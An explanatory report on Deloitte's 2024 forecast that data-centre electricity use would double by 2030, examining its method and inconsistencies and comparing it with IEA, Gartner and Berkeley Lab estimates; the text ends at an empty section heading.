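# Deloitte's 2024 forecast that data-centre electricity use would double by 2030

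## What Deloitte predicted and how it reached its figures

In November 2024 the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte forecast that data centres would use 536 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025, about 2% of the world's electricity, and 1,065 TWh in 2030. Data centres are buildings or rooms that hold servers and the storage, network and cooling equipment the servers need. Their electricity use rose only moderately for years after 2010, before the arrival of generative AI, software that writes text or makes images on request. Generative AI takes far more computing than serving a web page. Power companies want early estimates of what data centres will draw because plants and lines take years to build.

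The forecast is one chapter of *TMT Predictions 2025*, part of Deloitte's annual series on technology, media and telecommunications, which the firm released in New York on 19 November 2024 (Deloitte, 2024). Karthik Ramachandran, Duncan Stewart, Kate Hardin and Gillian Crossan of Deloitte signed the chapter. Each edition looks a year or more ahead, and in this one Deloitte also assessed some of its earlier predictions. It thought it had done very well but admitted some misses. For example, it had expected active deployments of Open RAN, a type of mobile network, to double from 35 to 70, but by March 2024 it could count only 45.

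### Units, and where the electricity goes

A gigawatt (GW) is a rate of electricity use, while a terawatt-hour (TWh) is an amount of electricity equal to one billion kilowatt-hours. A one-gigawatt load that runs all year, or 8,760 hours, uses 8.76 TWh.

Two ratios connect a data centre's capacity to its annual electricity use. The utilisation rate is the average share of that capacity that the equipment draws, which is usually below 100% because servers seldom run at full power all the time. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the building's total electricity use divided by the computing equipment's use. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead, while 1.5 means that cooling, power conversion and lighting use one unit of electricity for every two used by the computing equipment.

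In the chapter, Deloitte attributed roughly 40% of a data centre's electricity to servers and 38% to 40% to cooling. Power conditioning takes another 8% to 10%, network equipment and storage about 5% each, and lighting 1% or 2%. Servers, network equipment and storage together use about half the total, which gives a rather inefficient PUE (total electricity divided by the electricity used for computing) of about 2. Deloitte's companion study, *Powering artificial intelligence* (2024), gives an average PUE of 1.58 for 2023, down from 2.5 in 2007, and about 1.1 for the largest American technology companies. At 1.1, only about 9% of the electricity goes to anything other than computing. The chapter's split is therefore a poor guide to the new sites that hyperscalers, the few companies with very large cloud data centres, are building for AI.

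### The forecast and the case for it

Deloitte forecast that data-centre electricity use would rise by 99% between 2025 and 2030, or about 14.7% a year. It expected use to grow by 27% in 2026, to 681 TWh, and then by an average of just under 12% a year over the next four years.

Deloitte attributed the growth in electricity use to AI chips. An ordinary server processor uses 150 to 200 watts. Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, used 400 watts until 2022 and 700 watts in 2023, and Deloitte expected the 2024 generation to use 1,200 watts. Operators were also packing the chips more tightly, and Deloitte expected average power per server rack to rise from 36 kilowatts in 2023 to 50 kilowatts in 2027. Total AI computing capacity had been growing by 50% to 60% a quarter, or at least fivefold a year.

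Electricity use can grow much more slowly than that because AI started from a small base, about 11% of data-centre consumption in Deloitte's companion study, and because newer chips do more work per watt. Deloitte expected consumption of about 1,000 TWh in 2030 if AI and data-centre processing continued to become more efficient. Without those efficiency gains, consumption could pass 1,300 TWh, which would take growth of more than 19% a year from 2025. The headline figure of 1,065 TWh is close to the lower estimate, so it depends on most of the gains being achieved.

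Deloitte was optimistic about the growth it forecast, concluding that the technology and power industries "can and will jointly address these challenges". One reason was that data centres would still use a small share of the world's electricity, less than 4% at 1,065 TWh and less than 5% at 1,300 TWh. Another was that efficiency had limited the effect of rising demand before. Deloitte noted in the companion study that internet traffic has grown more than 17-fold since 2010, while data-centre electricity use grew moderately, because equipment improved and work moved from small company server rooms to large efficient sites. Technology companies also have money and a reason to spend it on the problem. They accounted for more than 68% of the contracts in which American companies bought renewable power over the year to February 2024.

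The point about scale holds up well. The point about containment is weaker, partly because it mixes two aims. A contract for solar power lowers a data centre's emissions but not its electricity use. Only better chips, cooling and software, or less computing, can lower that use. Deloitte also overstates its main example of a better chip. It says a new generation of chips can train a large AI model in 90 days on 8.6 gigawatt-hours, less than a tenth of what the older generation would need. But the chapter's endnote gives 4 megawatts for the new chips and 15 for the old ones over the same period, so the new chips would use a little over a quarter as much electricity, which is still a big saving.

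In Deloitte's forecast, data centres use a small share of the world's electricity but account for 22% of its growth between 2025 and 2030. They add 529 TWh, while Deloitte's figure for the world total rises by 2,373 TWh. Their load is also concentrated, so the world average understates the strain on some local grids. Data centres already take about a fifth of Ireland's electricity and, according to Deloitte's companion study, a quarter of northern Virginia's. Deloitte acknowledged these local strains at length.

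### How Deloitte got the numbers

Deloitte explains its method in two endnotes. It took the world's total electricity use and estimated the share data centres would take, which gave a figure in terawatt-hours. This top-down method does not involve counting servers or buildings.

The totals come from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). Its *International Energy Outlook 2023* projects that the world will use 91.4 quadrillion British thermal units (Btu) of electricity in 2025 and 99.5 quadrillion in 2030. At 293.07 TWh per quadrillion Btu, these convert exactly to the 26,787 and 29,160 TWh in Deloitte's endnote.

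| Year | World electricity (TWh) | Data centres (TWh) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 26,787 | 536 | 2.0% |
| 2026 | 27,256 | 681 | 2.5% |
| 2030 | 29,160 | 1,065 | 3.7% |

Deloitte estimated the shares from several published sources, then checked them in conversations with specialists in technology, energy and sustainability. It named SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm; the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body; the bank Goldman Sachs; and the news organisations Bloomberg and Latitude Media. It did not say which share came from which source or how it weighed the sources, so an outsider cannot repeat the calculation.

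Deloitte's figures for 2025 and 2026 match round percentages of the EIA's totals. 2.0% of 26,787 TWh is 535.7 TWh, which rounds to Deloitte's 536, and 2.5% of 27,256 TWh is 681.4 TWh, which rounds to its 681. For 2030, a share of 3.65% comes within 1 TWh of Deloitte's figure. Deloitte very likely chose the percentages and multiplied. If so, the 27% rise in 2026 results mostly from raising the share by half a percentage point, and the precision of "536" and "681" comes from the EIA's totals, not from precise knowledge of data centres. Changing the 2030 share by half a point would change that forecast by 146 TWh.

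The EIA released its totals in October 2023, before most forecasters had revised their figures for AI. It projected that electricity use in the whole commercial sector, which normally includes data centres, would rise by 1.7 quadrillion British thermal units, or about 500 TWh, between 2025 and 2030. In Deloitte's forecast, data centres alone add more than that, which would leave no growth for the world's shops, offices and schools. Adding another 500 TWh to the 2030 total would lower data centres' share only from 3.7% to 3.6%.

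The chapter's national figures are inconsistent with its world figure. Deloitte quoted forecasts that in 2026 data centres would use 260 TWh in the United States and 6% of national electricity demand in China. The Chinese edition added that China's data centres would use more than 400 TWh in 2025, or 4.1% of the country's electricity. On that basis, 6% is about 585 TWh, so American and Chinese data centres would together use about 845 TWh in 2026, more than the 681 TWh Deloitte gave for the entire world. Forecasters count different things as data centres, and Deloitte took these numbers from different sources without reconciling them.

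Deloitte made a separate mistake in its press release, which described 1,065 TWh as "4% of total global energy consumption". Its American release used the same wording. The 4%, rounded up from 3.7%, is a share of electricity. Energy also includes the petrol in cars, the gas in boilers and the coal in steelworks. The EIA put the total for 2030 at 698.2 quadrillion British thermal units, of which 1,065 TWh would be about 0.5%. The mistake may have started in the chapter's endnote, which labels the electricity totals "total energy consumption".

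### A second Deloitte estimate from the same month

*Powering artificial intelligence*, the companion study by a different team at Deloitte, also appeared in November 2024. The team built a bottom-up model of the types of server in use, the equipment around them and the trend in efficiency, and used market data to project the stock of servers to 2030. They estimated data-centre electricity use at 382 TWh in 2023 and projected 970 TWh for 2030 in their "High adoption" scenario. That is growth of 14.2% a year, very close to the chapter's 14.7%.

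The study and the chapter differ more in their consumption levels than in their growth rates. If consumption had risen steadily along the study's path, it would have reached about 500 TWh in 2025, but the chapter gives 536 TWh. To reach that level from 382 TWh in 2023, consumption would have had to grow by more than 18% a year.

The "High adoption" scenario assumes that AI servers continue to be installed at their recent pace. Data centres built for AI then grow by 43% a year and make up half of all data-centre demand by 2030. In the slower "Baseline" scenario, AI is limited to its simplest and most cost-effective uses, and its share stays around 30%. If other computing uses the same amount of electricity in both scenarios, as the study's results for 2050 suggest, total Baseline demand is roughly 700 TWh in 2030. The chapter's global figure for 2026 is almost as high.

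Deloitte also estimated how much electricity the best available technology could save in the high scenario. Higher utilisation, more efficient servers, lower power draw from idle servers and a better PUE would together cut 2030 use by 354 TWh, or 36%, to 616 TWh. This would require all operators to adopt what only the leaders now use, so the estimate is closer to a technical limit than a forecast.

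The chapter's central figure is about 10% above the high scenario of Deloitte's own more detailed model. Deloitte cautioned that the study's scenarios were meant for testing strategies, not for predicting the future as accurately as possible. It also assumed that no supply-side limits would hold back construction, though it named power and grid access as the most likely ones. Yet the study's summary gives "around 1,000 TWh" as its projection for 2030 without mentioning that this is the high case. The passage about 1,000 and 1,300 TWh appears in nearly the same words in both publications. The chapter's range therefore seems to come from the bottom-up study, while its headline figure is top-down, so the two match only loosely.

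The two percentages are also based on different world totals. In the study, 970 TWh is 2.7% of the world's electricity in 2030, which implies a total near 36,000 TWh, almost a quarter above the EIA's. Against that total, the chapter's 1,065 TWh would be 3.0% rather than 3.7%.

### AI's share in 2026

The chapter gives two incompatible figures for AI's share of data-centre power in 2026. Deloitte wrote that data centres would need 96 GW of critical power by 2026 and that AI could use more than 40% of it. In the next sentence it estimated that AI data centres would use 90 TWh in 2026, about 13% of the 681 TWh for all data centres. Forty per cent of 681 TWh would be 272 TWh, about three times that estimate. In its endnotes, Deloitte credits both figures to the same SemiAnalysis article from March 2024.

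Only the 96 GW figure is SemiAnalysis's own estimate. In *AI Datacenter Energy Dilemma*, Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) forecast that demand would rise from 49 GW in 2023 to 96 GW in 2026, including about 40 GW for AI. They based this on a database of more than 3,500 North American data centres, regional totals for the rest of the world and a forecast of AI chip shipments. They quoted the 90 TWh figure from *Electricity 2024*, a report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), in order to reject it. Deloitte repeated the figure but left out their objection that 90 TWh a year is only about 10 GW, less than they thought AI would need by early 2025.

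To compare gigawatts with terawatt-hours, one has to know what the gigawatts cover. Patel and colleagues defined critical IT power as the capacity available to servers and network equipment, without cooling or other building loads. They worked through an example with 20,480 GPUs. Each GPU, with its share of the surrounding equipment, needs 1,389 watts, so the cluster needs 28.4 megawatts of critical IT power. At 80% utilisation it draws about 22.8 megawatts on average. A PUE of 1.25 brings the building's draw back up to 28.4 megawatts, or about 0.25 TWh a year. The two adjustments cancel out (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), so on these assumptions each gigawatt of critical IT power means 8.76 TWh a year:

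- 96 GW for all data centres gives about 841 TWh.
- 40 GW for AI gives about 350 TWh.

The AI figure is the more reliable of the two because the example describes an AI cluster, and such clusters run close to full power, which conventional servers usually don't. At 50% utilisation and the 2023 average PUE of 1.58, the same 96 GW would come to only 664 TWh. No single conversion suits a mixture of old server rooms and new AI sites, so converting a forecast from gigawatts to terawatt-hours requires knowing both the utilisation and the PUE.

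Deloitte also counted cooling within the 96 GW, although SemiAnalysis had excluded it. If the 96 GW includes cooling, 80% utilisation gives 673 TWh, close to the chapter's 681 TWh. If cooling is additional, as SemiAnalysis defined it, the figures no longer match. The 90 TWh for AI is too low under either definition, since 40 GW at 80% utilisation is 280 TWh before any cooling. A newer forecast from the research firm Gartner (2026) has servers with AI chips using 31% of 565 TWh in 2026, or about 175 TWh without their cooling, which falls between the chapter's two versions of AI's share.

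## The IEA's projections and other forecasts for 2030

The IEA advises its 32 member countries on energy, and many other forecasters check their data-centre figures against its projections. Its central projection for data-centre electricity use in 2030 has risen from 945 TWh in April 2025 to about 1,000 TWh. Deloitte's forecast of 1,065 TWh is somewhat higher, and Gartner's latest forecast is much higher.

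### *Electricity 2024* and cryptocurrency

The IEA's *Electricity 2024*, published in January 2024, ten months before Deloitte's forecast, estimated that data centres, AI and cryptocurrency together used 460 TWh in 2022. It projected 620 to 1,050 TWh for 2026, with a central figure just above 800 TWh. The top of that range is about 70% above the bottom, even though 2026 was only two years away.

Cryptocurrency mining, the computing that keeps currencies such as Bitcoin running, made up about 110 TWh of the IEA's estimate for 2022 and about 160 TWh of its central figure for 2026. Without mining, those figures fall to 350 TWh and roughly 640 TWh. Deloitte's 681 TWh for 2026 is slightly above the IEA's figure for data centres alone, though well below the 800 TWh total that includes mining.

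### How the IEA builds its figure for 2030

*Energy demand from AI*, a chapter of the IEA's report *Energy and AI* (April 2025), estimated that data centres used 415 TWh in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity. It projected that they would use 945 TWh in 2030, just under 3%. The chapter covers company server rooms, sites that rent out space or computing, and hyperscale sites, but has no category for cryptocurrency mining.

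Deloitte started from data centres' share of the world's electricity, whereas the IEA starts from server shipments. The agency's follow-up report, *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), explains that its model uses past shipments and the industry's projections for the next five years. The most important input is the number of accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. In the central projection, annual accelerator shipments grow 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030. By then operators add about 20 GW of AI servers a year, not counting the power needed for cooling. Running at full power all year, those servers would use 175 TWh, more than a third of what all data centres used in 2025. Some will replace old servers and few will run at full power, but the projection is clearly sensitive to how many chips the industry ships.

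Data centres use electricity for storage, networks and buildings as well as for servers. According to the IEA, servers account for around 60% of the total in modern data centres. Cooling accounts for about 7% in efficient hyperscale sites and over 30% in less efficient company sites.

In the 2025 projection, electricity use by AI servers grows by 30% a year and use by conventional servers by 9%. AI servers account for almost half of the total increase, conventional servers for about a fifth, and cooling and other building loads for another fifth. The rest comes from storage and network equipment.

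This method has an advantage over Deloitte's because outsiders can challenge its individual assumptions. Someone who expects chip factories to expand faster can raise the shipment figures and recalculate the projection. But the method depends on the industry's own sales outlook, and the IEA acknowledges substantial uncertainty about how much electricity data centres use even today.

### The four cases

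The IEA set three alternative cases beside its central projection, the Base Case.

| Case | What it assumes | 2030 (TWh) | 2035 (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Current trends in AI, investment and supply bottlenecks | 945 | About 1,200 |
| Lift-Off | Faster AI adoption, with bottlenecks easing over time | About 1,250 | Over 1,700 |
| High Efficiency | Base Case demand for computing, met with better software, chips and buildings | Roughly 800 to 900 | About 970 |
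| Headwinds | Slower AI adoption, less investment and local delays | About 700 | About 700 |

Some of these figures are inferences. Spencer and Singh recall that use triples by 2030 in the Lift-Off Case, and three times 415 TWh is 1,245 TWh. In the Headwinds Case, use levels off at around 700 TWh after 2030, so it should be near that level in 2030. The High Efficiency Case has savings of more than 15% by 2035. A 15% saving as early as 2030 would put the total at about 800 TWh, and a smaller saving would leave it closer to the Base Case. The Base Case figure for 2035 follows from the IEA's statement that use in the Lift-Off Case is around 45% higher.

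Even in the Headwinds Case, data centres use about two-thirds more electricity in 2030 than in 2024. Deloitte's forecast of 1,065 TWh falls between the Base and Lift-Off cases, somewhat nearer the Base Case. The 1,300 TWh that Deloitte thought possible without further efficiency gains is slightly above the Lift-Off Case.

The High Efficiency Case probably overstates what efficiency alone would save, because it holds demand for AI at the Base Case level. Cheaper computing tends to attract more use, an effect called the Jevons paradox, and Spencer and Singh say this is already happening with AI.

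### The IEA's revisions in 2026

In April 2026 the IEA estimated that data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025 and projected that they would use 950 TWh in 2030. It had raised its 2030 projection by only 5 TWh in a year of very heavy investment. According to the summary of the IEA's April report, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025 and were expected to spend 75% more in 2026.

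Spencer and Singh conceded that this spending seemed to justify a higher figure. They kept the Base Case because shortages of memory chips, electrical equipment and grid connections limit how fast spending can produce working data centres. They also thought that lists of planned projects were a poor guide, since many will never be built.

The Lift-Off case now stays closer to the Base Case in the near term because of the same shortages. The two lower cases now diverge from the Base Case later, because investment has momentum and newer uses of AI, such as agents that carry out long tasks, need much more computing. The plausible range for 2030 has therefore narrowed from both sides, but it remains very wide after 2030.

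The April report also projects that AI-focused data centres will use around 465 TWh in 2030, more than three times their 2025 level. Slides for the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) show conventional data centres' electricity use growing by 40% over the same period. Together these figures imply that AI-focused sites account for roughly 70% of the growth. The 2025 report put AI's share at "almost half", but it counted only the AI servers, whereas the newer share covers whole buildings, including their cooling, networks and any ordinary servers.

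The IEA's latest projection comes from its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published on 19 November 2026, and uses the scenario set out in *The Stated Policies Scenario* (IEA, 2026). Under that scenario, data centres would use roughly 1,000 TWh of electricity a year by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reports the same total and describes it as double the current level.

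The rise from 950 to about 1,000 TWh is weak evidence that the IEA has become more bullish about AI. The increase is only 5%, the second figure is a round number, and the two come from different frameworks. The Base Case is a central projection for data centres, while the Stated Policies Scenario covers the whole energy system. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, explains that the latter scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force, but does not assume that governments will meet all their pledges. He also notes that the main scenarios changed little from the year before.

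The IEA is also more cautious than Deloitte in how it presents its figures. *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*, part of the 2025 *Outlook*, presents the agency's scenarios, "none of which is a forecast". Each shows what would follow from a set of assumptions. Deloitte and Gartner present their figures as predictions, so an inaccurate figure would count more heavily against them.

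### Gartner's higher forecast

In November 2025, Gartner forecast that data centres' electricity use would rise from 448 TWh in 2025 to 980 TWh in 2030, close to the IEA's projection for 2030. In June 2026, it raised its 2030 forecast by at least 22%, to more than 1,200 TWh.

The June forecast starts from a higher level, which explains about a third of the change. It puts 2026 use at 565 TWh, while the November forecast would have reached about 524 TWh that year at a constant growth rate. The rest of the change comes from faster growth, about 21% a year instead of 17%.

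Gartner's new total is close to the IEA's original Lift-Off Case, which also requires growth of about 20% a year. Two months before Gartner's forecast, the IEA had judged that bottlenecks were making such fast near-term growth less likely. The IEA thinks electricity use could still be higher than expected, but mainly after 2030, when new chip factories and power equipment could ease the shortages. The two forecasters therefore disagree more about how soon the industry can supply the computing than about demand for it.

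The scale of investment supports Gartner's forecast, as does the spread of AI uses that need far more computing than a short text answer. But Gartner's figure changed by more than 220 TWh between two editions seven months apart, while the IEA's changed by about 55 TWh over 19 months. Gartner may have reacted sooner to real news, but a forecast that changes so much so quickly can easily change again.

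The IEA's Headwinds Case provides a useful low estimate for 2030, and the slower scenario in Deloitte's companion study implies roughly the same total, about 700 TWh. Reaching that level from the IEA's figure of 485 TWh for 2025 would take growth of less than 8% a year. The IEA estimates that use grew by 17% in 2025, so growth would have to slow sharply and soon.

### The forecasts side by side

The table gives every 2030 total as a share of the same world figure, 33,600 TWh. This is the IEA's forecast in *Electricity 2026*, as reported in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. *Electricity 2024* has no 2030 total, so its row shows the range for 2026.

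| Forecast | Published | Starting level (TWh) | 2030 total (TWh) | Growth per year | Share of world electricity in 2030 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, *Electricity 2024* | January 2024 | 460 (2022) | None; 620–1,050 in 2026 | 8–23% | None | Data centres, AI and cryptocurrency |
| Deloitte, main forecast | November 2024 | 536 (2025) | 1,065 | 14.7% | 3.2% | Data centres, from a mix of published estimates |
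| Deloitte, companion study, high scenario | November 2024 | 382 (2023) | 970 | 14.2% | 2.9% | Data centres, from a model of servers and other equipment |
| IEA, *Energy and AI*, Base Case | April 2025 | 415 (2024) | 945 | 14.7% | 2.8% | Company, rented and hyperscale data centres, with cooling |
| Gartner | November 2025 | 448 (2025) | 980 | 16.9% | 2.9% | Data centres; the separate figure for AI servers omits their cooling |
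| Spencer and Singh, Base Case | April 2026 | 485 (2025) | 950 | 14.4% | 2.8% | As in *Energy and AI* |
| Gartner | June 2026 | 565 (2026) | Over 1,200 | About 21% | About 3.6% | As in November 2025 |
| IEA, *World Energy Outlook 2026* | November 2026 | About 500 (current) | About 1,000 | About 15% | 3.0% | Data centres |

Deloitte's main forecast and the IEA's 2025 report both project growth of 14.7% a year. Deloitte's total grows by a factor of 1.99 in five years, and the IEA's by 2.28 in six. Their 2030 totals differ because they start from different levels. At a steady growth rate, the IEA's 415 TWh in 2024 becomes 476 TWh in 2025. Deloitte's 2025 figure of 536 TWh is 13% higher, and its 2030 total is also 13% above the IEA's. Applying Deloitte's growth rate to the IEA's later estimate of 485 TWh for 2025 gives 964 TWh for 2030, only 14 TWh more than the IEA's April 2026 forecast.

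This agreement supports the two forecasts less than it may seem to. Their methods were so different that they could have reached the same rate partly by luck. Both also drew on an industry whose companies agreed on how many AI chips they would sell.

### The effect of the world total and of what counts

Deloitte's forecast of 1,065 TWh for data centres is 3.7% of the world electricity use it assumed for 2030, but 3.2% of the IEA's higher total. Deloitte based its world total on an EIA projection in which electricity use grows by 1.7% a year from 2025. *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, part of the IEA's *Electricity 2026*, projects growth of 3.6% a year, with industry, electric vehicles, air conditioning and data centres all adding to demand.

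The EIA's total already looks too low. The IEA's later update, *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, put world consumption at 28,600 TWh in 2025 and forecast growth of 3.6% in 2026. That would bring it to about 29,600 TWh, more than Deloitte's total for 2030. The update's 2025 figure is 400 TWh higher than the one in *Electricity 2026*, a difference almost as large as data centres' consumption that year.

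The choice of total affects data centres' share of growth even more. That share is 22% in Deloitte's forecast, but about 10% if the same 529 TWh of extra use is measured against the IEA's projected increase of 5,400 TWh in total electricity use. In the United States, however, the IEA expects data centres to account for around half of all growth in electricity use to 2030.

Differences in what counts as a data centre can affect the figures even more, most clearly for China. The IEA projected in 2025 that China's data centres would use about 175 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024, an increase of 170%. That implies roughly 100 TWh in 2024 and 280 TWh in 2030, but the Chinese edition of Deloitte's forecast gave more than 400 TWh for 2025. Different growth assumptions can't explain a gap of nearly 300 TWh so close to the starting year, so the two figures almost certainly cover different facilities.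 For the United States, the IEA projected an increase of 240 TWh, or 130%, which implies about 185 TWh in 2024 and around 245 TWh in 2026. That is fairly close to the 260 TWh that Deloitte quoted for 2026. The gap for China is larger than the gap of about 250 TWh between the IEA's and Gartner's mid-2026 forecasts for the whole world in 2030.

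## How the forecast compares with 2025 and 2026

Deloitte's figures of 536 TWh for 2025 and 681 TWh for 2026 can only be compared with modelled estimates, because nobody meters the world's data centres as a group. Utilities bill individual sites, but governments publish few statistics on data centres. The estimates have margins of error about as large as some of the differences between them and Deloitte's figures. Those for 2026 are still partly forecasts because the year is not over.

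### How researchers estimate electricity use

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, an American government research centre, runs one of the best-documented models, though it covers only the United States. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) describe the latest version in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*. They start with market data on how many servers and AI chips manufacturers ship each year. To estimate how many machines are running, they assume a working life, which is five years for servers with AI chips. They multiply the number of each type of machine by its average power, then add storage and network equipment to get the electricity that the computing equipment uses. Finally, they multiply that total by PUE to account for cooling and power losses.

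Average power is a particularly uncertain step. A server draws less when idle than when working, so the laboratory weights the two levels by utilisation, which it measures by computing work rather than by power:

average power = working power × utilisation + idle power × (1 − utilisation)

An AI server that draws 10 kilowatts when working and 2 when idle would average 8.4 kilowatts if it trained models at 80% utilisation. If it answered users' requests, its utilisation might be only 20%, because operators must keep enough servers ready for the busiest hours, and it would average 3.6 kilowatts. Raising its idle power to 3 kilowatts and its utilisation to 30% would bring that average to 5.1 kilowatts, over 40% more, with no change in the number of servers.

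Smith and colleagues had few measurements to guide such choices. Some industry experts told them that idle power could reach half of a server's maximum, while a hardware architect at a large chip company supported their figure of 20%. Chip counts are also uncertain because companies that design their own AI chips rarely disclose how many they install. The laboratory's market data assigns all of those chips to the United States, although Google rents out some of its own in Taiwan and the Netherlands. These uncertainties affect estimates of past use too. The laboratory had put American data-centre electricity use in 2023 at 176 TWh, but its new figures imply about 168 TWh, mainly because it now counts fewer GPU shipments and assumes that servers answering requests are less busy.

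Many published estimates have less reliable sourcing. *Sources of data center energy estimates* (Mytton and Ashtine, 2022) examined 258 estimates from 46 publications and the 676 sources behind them. Only 31% of the sources were peer-reviewed, 11% had broken web links, and another 10% were cited in too little detail to locate. About 43% of the publications used data from the market-research firm IDC, much of which is private.

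The review also found that estimates depended heavily on the method. Bottom-up models, such as Berkeley's, count equipment, while extrapolations take a starting value and assume that electricity use will follow another quantity, often internet traffic. The two types began from similar values but soon diverged, and the highest estimate for 2030 was 8,253 TWh, more than a quarter of all the electricity the world used in 2025. Deloitte's top-down forecast doesn't fit neatly into either type, and its result depends on the methods its sources used to estimate data centres' share of the world's electricity.

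Careful models can also produce different estimates. Mytton's *Extrapolation of data center energy estimates* found only two credible figures for 2020, 196 TWh and 400 TWh. The gap came mainly from whether the modellers counted cryptocurrency mining and how much computing they thought had moved from old server rooms to the cloud.

In *Data Centre Energy Use*, Kamiya and Coroamă (2025) reviewed more than 100 studies and reached a narrower range, concluding that data centres used 300 to 380 TWh in 2023, excluding cryptocurrency. The best global studies averaged 335 TWh, and adding up regional studies gave a central figure of 360 TWh. They also collected data from 60 of the largest operators, which again gave 300 to 380 TWh. This check is useful because it starts from companies' own energy figures, though Kamiya and Coroamă still had to estimate use by all other operators.

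Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* takes its current figures from Berkeley, the IEA and the Electric Power Research Institute, which works from lists of American construction projects. Mytton thinks their historical numbers now broadly agree, but he still calls them proxies. The agreement between Berkeley and the IEA is weaker evidence than it seems, because the IEA extended Berkeley's method to the rest of the world. A mistake about chip shipments or utilisation could therefore push both estimates in the same direction.

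### The level in 2025

Deloitte's figure of 536 TWh for 2025 is about 10% above the IEA's estimate of 485 TWh and 20% above Gartner's 447 TWh. Kamiya and Coroamă's range for 2023 also suggests that Deloitte started too high. Even from the top of that range, electricity use would have had to grow 19% a year to reach Deloitte's figure in 2025, compared with 13% to reach the IEA's and about 8% to reach Gartner's.

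An estimate from the International Data Center Authority (IDCA), a think tank, is closer to Deloitte's. According to the IET, a British engineering institution, the IDCA estimated that data centres used 1.9% of the world's electricity in mid-2025. That would be about 540 TWh if the IDCA used a world total similar to the IEA's. Deloitte's figure is therefore at the high end of current estimates. The IEA's deserves more weight because the agency has explained its model in some detail and its figure fits better with the evidence for 2023.

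Deloitte's forecast of data centres' share of world electricity use in 2025 was further off than its forecast in terawatt-hours. Deloitte put the share at 2%, while the IEA's estimates of 485 TWh for data centres and 28,600 TWh for the world give 1.7%. The gap in terawatt-hours was smaller because Deloitte's world total was about 6% lower than the IEA's. Two per cent of the IEA's world total would have been 572 TWh, or 18% above the IEA's estimate for data centres.

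The IEA estimates that data-centre electricity use grew by 17% in 2025, while all electricity use grew by 3%. Use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%. Judging by the agency's projection for 2030, these sites probably used about 150 TWh in 2025, so 50% growth would mean they added about 50 TWh of the roughly 70 TWh increase for all data centres. Gartner's growth rates imply a similar split, with AI-optimised servers adding 43 TWh of a 60 TWh increase. Deloitte was right that AI would drive growth, although its starting estimate of data-centre use was too high.

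### The level in 2026

Deloitte's forecast of 681 TWh for 2026 is about a fifth above Gartner's 565 TWh, the same proportional gap as in 2025. The two firms expected almost the same growth in 2026, 27% for Deloitte and 26% for Gartner. Applying Deloitte's growth rate to Gartner's 2025 figure gives 568 TWh, so nearly all of the 2026 gap comes from the difference between their 2025 figures.

That agreement only modestly supports Deloitte's growth rate, which probably came from adding half a percentage point to data centres' share. Gartner's figure may also be too high. Steady growth from the IEA's 485 TWh in 2025 to its April projection of 950 TWh in 2030 would put use at about 555 TWh in 2026. Reaching 681 TWh from the IEA's starting level would take 40% growth in one year.

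A later IDCA estimate, published in July 2026, put data centres at 2% of the world's electricity use. That is about 570 TWh of the IEA's world total for 2025, or 590 TWh of its forecast total for 2026, both well below Deloitte's 2026 figure of 681 TWh. Deloitte had expected a share of 2.5%, while Gartner's 565 TWh would be 1.9% of the IEA's forecast total. Gartner expects data centres to pass Deloitte's 2026 figure about a year late, with use forecast at 702 TWh in 2027.

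Gartner expects data-centre power demand to reach 132 GW in 2026, up from 104 GW in 2025. That is well above the 96 GW that Deloitte relayed for 2026, even though Gartner expects much less electricity use than Deloitte did. If data centres drew 132 GW all year, they would use 1,156 TWh, about twice Gartner's forecast, so the 132 GW must be closer to a maximum than an average. Smith and colleagues likewise estimate that American data centres use around 50% of their grid connections' capacity on average, because operators need spare capacity for breakdowns and maintenance.

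### AI's part

Deloitte's low figure for AI's electricity use in 2026 was 90 TWh, which it took from other publications. Gartner's figure for 2025 was already higher. Gartner's breakdown for 2025 to 2027 is below, and its figures for 2026 and 2027 are forecasts.

| Electricity use (TWh) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-optimised servers | 95 | 175 | 258 |
| Conventional servers | 193 | 195 | 200 |
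| Cooling and other infrastructure | 159 | 195 | 243 |
| All data centres | 447 | 565 | 702 |

Gartner's figure of 175 TWh for AI-optimised servers in 2026 is nearly twice the 90 TWh in Deloitte's chapter. In Gartner's forecast, electricity use by conventional servers barely changes, and AI-optimised servers begin to use more than conventional ones in 2027.

Deloitte's total for 2026 was too high and its AI figure too low, so its implied figure for other uses was especially high. Subtracting the 90 TWh for AI from the total of 681 TWh leaves 591 TWh for other uses. The same subtraction in Gartner's forecast leaves 390 TWh, which includes the cooling for AI servers. By Gartner's figures, Deloitte was 201 TWh too high on other uses and 85 TWh too low on AI, a net gap of 116 TWh.

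These comparisons are only approximate because the categories differ. Deloitte's 90 TWh was for "AI data centers", which suggests whole buildings, while Gartner's 175 TWh leaves out cooling. Smith and colleagues estimate a PUE of about 1.145 for American sites with AI equipment. At that ratio, Gartner's AI-optimised servers and their overhead would use about 200 TWh in 2026, which widens the gap with Deloitte's figure. The IEA's category covers whole buildings but leaves out AI servers in data centres it does not class as AI-focused.

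The forecast was difficult largely because forecasters did not know how much electricity AI was already using. Kamiya and Coroamă found estimates of 10 to 50 TWh for 2023, and few companies report AI's use separately. But the forecast of 90 TWh for 2026 was too low under any of these definitions, since AI-focused sites used around 150 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA.

### The United States, China and Ireland

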